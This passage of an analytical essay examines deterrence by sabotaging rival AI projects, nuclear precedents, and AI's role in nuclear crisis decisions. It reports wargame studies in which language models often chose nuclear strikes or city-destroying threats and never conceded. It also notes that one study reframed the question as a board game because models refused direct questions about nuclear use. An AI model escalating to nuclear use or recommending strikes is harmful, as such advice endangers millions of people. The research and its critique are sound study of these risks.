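Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. Forbidding fully automated research does not solve this problem, because AI already assists researchers and its share of the work can grow gradually. MIRI adds that a model trained for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and that its developers can make it more capable after training.

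Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. In a standoff over AI, early, mild sabotage could show a rival where the red line was.

Ambiguity is less of a problem with the power grid, because everyone would recognise a deliberate blackout as an attack. But AI companies train larger models every year for ordinary commercial reasons, so a rival would have to decide which model justified sabotage.

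Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, and a state that spotted a violation would have longer to respond. But states would also give up a lot of useful AI. His proposal is closer to a ban on the means of building superintelligence than to a standoff between states that are about to build it.

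### Sabotage that only delays

Even well-timed sabotage may not stop a project for long. Developers who discover tampering with a model can restore an earlier copy. Physical damage may be limited too. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and spread among more operators, who could respond to an attack by switching off the power. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries down, but they kept making progress.

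*Against racing to AGI* suggests that any delay would be temporary, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until developers could pass today's frontier without a large data centre. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, raised a different problem in March 2025. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well try to complete it.

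Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that keeps pursuing it has to spend money and effort protecting its project, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate shows others what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response.

Delay helps if governments use the time to make AI safer or to agree on inspections. But if two states keep racing while they sabotage each other, deterrence has failed and they are in a slow conflict that could escalate. Root finds a similar outcome in a simple model of the race between the United States and China, where sabotage is each side's best choice even though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the model even less stable.

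### Attacking a nuclear power

Rehman and his co-authors also doubted that states would carry out the threat. According to Mazarr, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a limited attack might be too dangerous, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of warning to show that vague threats work, but such a warning would also help protect American data centres from sabotage.

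A missile attack would be especially hard to keep limited. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could not assure the Americans that long-range missiles fired at their data centres carried no nuclear warheads. A Chinese leader who agreed with Fearon that nuclear arsenals will survive AI would also have less reason to risk such an attack.

Threats of covert attack are more believable. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a state is hard to deter if it expects its attack to remain secret, though attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently easy to damage, because most laboratories have lax security, large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. They are probably right about the present,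 but *Against racing to AGI* warns that better security, partly through AI systems that fix software flaws, could block cyberattacks and covert sabotage first, leaving states with only missiles.

Leaders would also have to see a rival's AI project as something worth fighting over. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training AI is normal today and bombing a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and observe that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states into a preventive war over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises its finding as that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. MAIM therefore faces a problem, because it cannot deter officials unless they understand what superintelligence could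 do, and that understanding may also make them more likely to attack.

Karl Mueller suggests that China might not want to attack American laboratories. If its leaders expect to copy American advances quickly and use them better than the United States does, they may prefer spying on the laboratories to destroying them.

Delaney roughly estimates the chance that this kind of deterrence would work, treating the United States as the leader in AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is about 25 percent. These figures are one researcher's judgements. They also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6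 × 0.4) that Chinese attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down. The 25 percent is not the chance that threats alone would keep the peace, because it counts only cases in which China has already attacked.

### Protecting AI projects instead

Later proposals from RAND assume the opposite, that states will be calmer if nobody can easily destroy their AI projects. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other's progress closely, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would disperse and protect their data centres and prepare society for attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy has similar aims and adds ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

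These proposals resemble the stable part of the Cold War more closely than MAIM does, because they protect what an attacker would most want to destroy. They also don't require a state to decide when a rival has gone too far. But a data centre that can survive an attack can also be used for a dash for superintelligence. Karl Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot both protect its AI as fully as possible and reassure its rivals by leaving it exposed.

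Which approach is safer depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If he is right, leaving data centres exposed mostly raises the risk of an unnecessary attack. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a recursion, in which AI builds better AI, well-protected projects could leave the losing side with no way to stop the winner short of war. Some measures make sense either way, such as better methods for tracing attacks and talks between the United States and China about dangers both want to avoid.

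### Closer precedents than the long peace

Attempts to stop states from getting nuclear weapons are a better guide to MAIM than the long peace is.

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Some Americans and Britons urged a preventive attack, but the United States did not launch one | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and sounded out the Soviets about joint action | It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
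| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger secret programme, which lasted until the 1991 Gulf War |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor | Syria did not retaliate, and is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Iran, around 2010 | Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and expanded its programme |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites | Iran fired missiles in return, and early American estimates of the delay ranged from months to two years |

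These cases support part of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. States sometimes attack a rival's project before it succeeds, and such an attack need not start a large war. But none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and all were much weaker than the United States. The attacks worked best against a single reactor, which is easier to find and harder to replace than computing spread over many sites. Iraq's response to the Osirak raid and Iran's to Stuxnet also fit the critics' view that sabotage delays a determined state and may strengthen its resolve.

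The list leaves out governments that feared an attack and so never started a weapons programme. Those would be the real successes of deterrence, but they are hard to identify. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their nuclear ambitions under American pressure, but both depended on the United States for protection, which gave it a kind of leverage it does not have over China.

The nuclear record also contains both errors from the worked example. In September 1949, about three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still reported mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. In August 1964, American intelligence judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one in October. In the worst false alarm, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In all three cases, analysts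 were looking for a technology they already understood.

Among confrontations between two nuclear powers, the Cuban missile crisis is probably the closest match. Kennedy threatened to attack Soviet missile sites before they were all ready, and the Soviets removed the missiles. He had photographs of the sites and a clear demand, and a government facing a secret AI project might lack both. In return, he also pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Even so, he thought there was a serious risk of war.

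Most of the 77 nuclear years deserve a carry-over weight w close to zero as evidence that threats of sabotage can stop a dash for superintelligence, because the superpowers were not making such threats against each other's research. The long peace may even count against MAIM where it relies on threats to attack data centres. The more that fear of nuclear war explains why the great powers have not bombed one another's homelands, the less credible a threat to bomb data centres there should be. Such a threat is not empty, though, because limited attacks on nuclear states do happen, as India and Pakistan showed in May 2025.

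## Crisis decisions when AI advises or acts

A limited attack on a nuclear power stays limited only if someone on each side decides to stop. In the nuclear record, people made all of those decisions, and many had time to doubt their information. Kennedy had almost two weeks during the Cuban missile crisis, and even Petrov had a few minutes. If AI takes over part of this work, some of that record will be evidence about how governments used to decide, not how they decide now.

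AI could sort warnings before a leader sees them, advise the leader, or respond autonomously to an attack. So far, militaries mostly use it to sort information, and mostly in conventional war. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's plans for AI. The Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and has used AI to support its operations in Iran. But a nuclear crisis could grow out of a conventional war in which AI had already shaped what the leaders knew.

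### Less room for doubt

New weapons may leave leaders less time to decide. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), P. W. Singer, who studies technology and war, points to boost-glide missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences. He estimates that they cut the time for assessing an incoming attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. With so little time, the proof that Petrov's alarm was false would have come too late. (Satellites can still detect the launch itself, so countries that rely on radar lose the most time.)

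People also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, especially under stress. Daryl Kimball, writing in Arms Control Today, worries about this automation bias and about commanders choosing from a menu of options that an algorithm has drawn up. Overtrust can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate machine. Suppose a warning system produces ten serious false alarms a decade, and officers wrongly accept 1 percent of them. AI then cuts the false alarms to two, but officers now accept 10 percent because the system is nearly always right. The expected number of accepted false alarms doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 a decade. In this example, AI makes the system safer only if officers accept fewer than 5 percent of its false alarms.

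The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that today's AI could already help cause a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis, speeding up escalation and amplifying their mental blind spots (Slovic and Lin 2026, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*). If AI filters the information to prevent overload, a single error could affect everything a leader sees. In 1979, radars and satellites exposed NORAD's false alarm because they did not depend on the faulty display. If two kinds of sensor each have an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm on a given day, both will give false alarms on about one day in 10,000. If the same program interprets both and its mistakes affect both, the chance of a joint false alarm could be close to one in 100.

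Automated systems on opposite sides could also escalate before anyone can intervene. Suppose each side's cyber defences respond to every attack with one that is 50 percent stronger. After ten rounds, the attacks would be about 58 times as strong as the first. Leaders would have ten days to notice and stop the exchange at one round a day, but only ten seconds at one round a second. If each response were 20 percent weaker than the attack before it, the exchange would die out at any speed. The danger therefore depends on the rules for responding, which each side keeps secret. Singer expects rival military AI systems to meet for the first time in a real confrontation, because no country will reveal its own beforehand.

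### The King's College London games

The best-known evidence on how AI would handle a nuclear crisis comes from Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

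On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000, which the models could not see. A nuclear-level move carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed it up by one to three steps.

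In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side made a move worth 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. News reports misreported this as the models using nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns.

The rate of nuclear use per game is much higher than the rate per decision. The average game contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 10 percent chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 96 percent of games would include it. Even with a 2 percent chance, 47 percent of games would.

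The threshold of 450 is also rather broad. It starts at a nuclear strike on a military target, but two of the actions above it, worth 850 and 950, are only threats to destroy cities. Payne reports three cases of such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so a few of the 20 games may have involved no nuclear explosion. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

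The scoring also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained "territory", and a side won by gaining enough of it. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so one side could launch everything first and win, which second-strike capability is supposed to make impossible.

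Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side that was ahead won, so nobody could retaliate for a nuclear strike on the last turn. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure. But he concedes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including one in which the enemy was about to strike first, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

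The models never chose the eight actions involving a concession, even when they were losing. Nuclear-level moves made the opponent de-escalate only 25 percent of the time, and more often provoked escalation. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did little to restrain the models. That may be true, but in these games a concession could only lose territory. Payne also doubts that the human record proves the taboo is strong, because the crisis that would have broken it may never have happened.

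### Other experiments and human players

Later experiments have found both much lower and much higher rates of nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of their answers about escalation, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

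Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game with a single decision. The model advises a nuclear power, and launching always wins. The opponent has no nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation could not explain any restraint, and the game tests something closer to the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Several models launched nearly every time, even when their side was already winning. For some models, the result depended on the language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

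All three experiments included GPT-5.2, so its results show how much the design matters.

| Experiment | The decision | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five, in a crisis between states | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns, and the side that is ahead at the end wins | 100% of games |
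| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation, and launching wins | 93–100% of answers |

These rates don't measure how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. A model advising a real president would know that the war was real, that it wouldn't end after a set number of turns, and that its advice might kill people.

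Data on human players are scarce, and the studies by Payne, Jensen and Touchent included no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame of a US-China crisis. According to Payne, it found that the models were significantly more aggressive, while Jensen and colleagues write only that they "can be more aggressive". The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models or humans would use nuclear weapons sooner. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models it tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, though nuclear use was rare. It also cites earlier research by Emery, which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because the players felt the weight of their decisions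 less.

People's restraint also depends on framing. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, though these too recorded answers rather than actual decisions. Opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as expected American troop deaths rose, and people appalled by a strike that killed thousands of civilians might support it if the alternative was an attack that killed millions.

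Simulations are better at disproving claims than at estimating risks. A single recommendation of a nuclear strike refutes the claim that a model would never make one, but even a thousand answers without one cannot prove it. Simulations can also show that a model is unreliable. When Jensen and colleagues asked models the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others. The experiments do not show what happens in the most likely arrangement, where a president and a staff of experts use such a model together.

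### The case that people are the danger

Singer thinks these experiments study the wrong problem, because no government will let AI decide on nuclear war. An enemy could feed the system false information, and there are no past nuclear wars between two armed sides to train it on. No leader would want to give up the most important decision of their life, and in China the authority to launch belongs to one man. Nor do militaries have much need for AI here, since they choose most nuclear targets long in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects that China's military had published, none of which was for nuclear decisions. (A secret project would not have been among them.)

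He does think AI makes it more likely that people will start a nuclear war. They may race to build AI because they fear falling behind for good, misjudge a rival's AI, or believe fake images. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online. Leaders also tend to misunderstand new weapons. Before 1914, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and four years of trench warfare proved them wrong.

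Singer's argument is convincing on delegating the launch decision but much less so on advice. He argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine, but a leader can depend on AI without consulting it. If officers use AI to decide which signals are worth reporting, the president may hear a summary from a trusted general and not know that the AI left something out.

The Soviet Union's Dead Hand is also a partial counterexample, though it left the final decision to a lower-level official (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may accept more automation than Singer expects.

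### Better warnings and stronger threats

AI could also make crises safer. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) reports that some Chinese experts argue better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information about rivals they do not trust, and more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgments. Software that checked every launch against the notices countries send out beforehand might have ended Russia's alarm over the Norwegian rocket in 1995 within seconds.

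An AI adviser also does not get tired or frightened, and it can look for alternatives that people in a tense meeting have missed. But today's models are not very consistent, and a more consistent model is not necessarily more cautious. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

Automation could have the uncomfortable benefit of making nuclear threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, if Russia had automated it.

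This is Schelling's problem of threats that nobody would choose to carry out. In the earlier example of a disputed city, the challenger should back down once the risk of war passes about 1 percent. It can therefore ignore a nuclear threat that it thinks a human leader would carry out one time in 500, but it should give way if it thinks a machine would carry out the threat nine times in ten. The defender should accept at most a 2.9 percent risk of war, so the machine is worth having only if its chance of launching by mistake is lower than that. If both sides automate their threats over the same city and neither gives way, war is almost certain.

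A survey can simply state that a threat is automated, but a real government would have to prove both that it was and that the government had not kept a secret off switch. Automation might therefore add less credibility in practice than in the experiment, though a government might still try it.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements.

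| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) |
| Russia | Human judgment plays a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) |
| China | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons will continue at all times (2022) |
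| France | People will control all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, jointly with the United States and Britain) |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | It supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use |
| Israel and North Korea | No comparable commitment |

These commitments are vague, and some are not firm. Saalman points out that in 2025 China returned to a broader promise of human control over "relevant weapon systems", which does not mention nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that governments have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. Keeping a human in the loop could still mean giving a president only two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

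Most of the promises also cover only nuclear weapons, although a crisis may begin with automated cyberattacks or drones. Presidents Trump and Xi may have made a broader promise. The US treasury secretary said on 20 November that they had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

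A binding treaty would be very hard to verify. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that this makes governments unlikely to agree on limits, even if they accepted very intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could change its software as soon as they left. Inspectors also could not fully test the software because, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not escalate a conflict catastrophically.

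Even if states fully kept their promise that a person will give the final order, much of the danger would remain, because people controlled the weapons in all the near misses of the Cold War. Disaster was avoided partly because some of them had independent evidence or enough time to doubt a warning, and the promise protects neither. The American and French wording comes closest to doing so, because it also covers the information that goes into the decision. Kimball proposes that nuclear states stop planning to retaliate immediately, which would give leaders more time, and report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations. If governments adopted these proposals and kept some sources of warning separate from AI, the record of human restraint would be a much better guide to how they would behave in a crisis.
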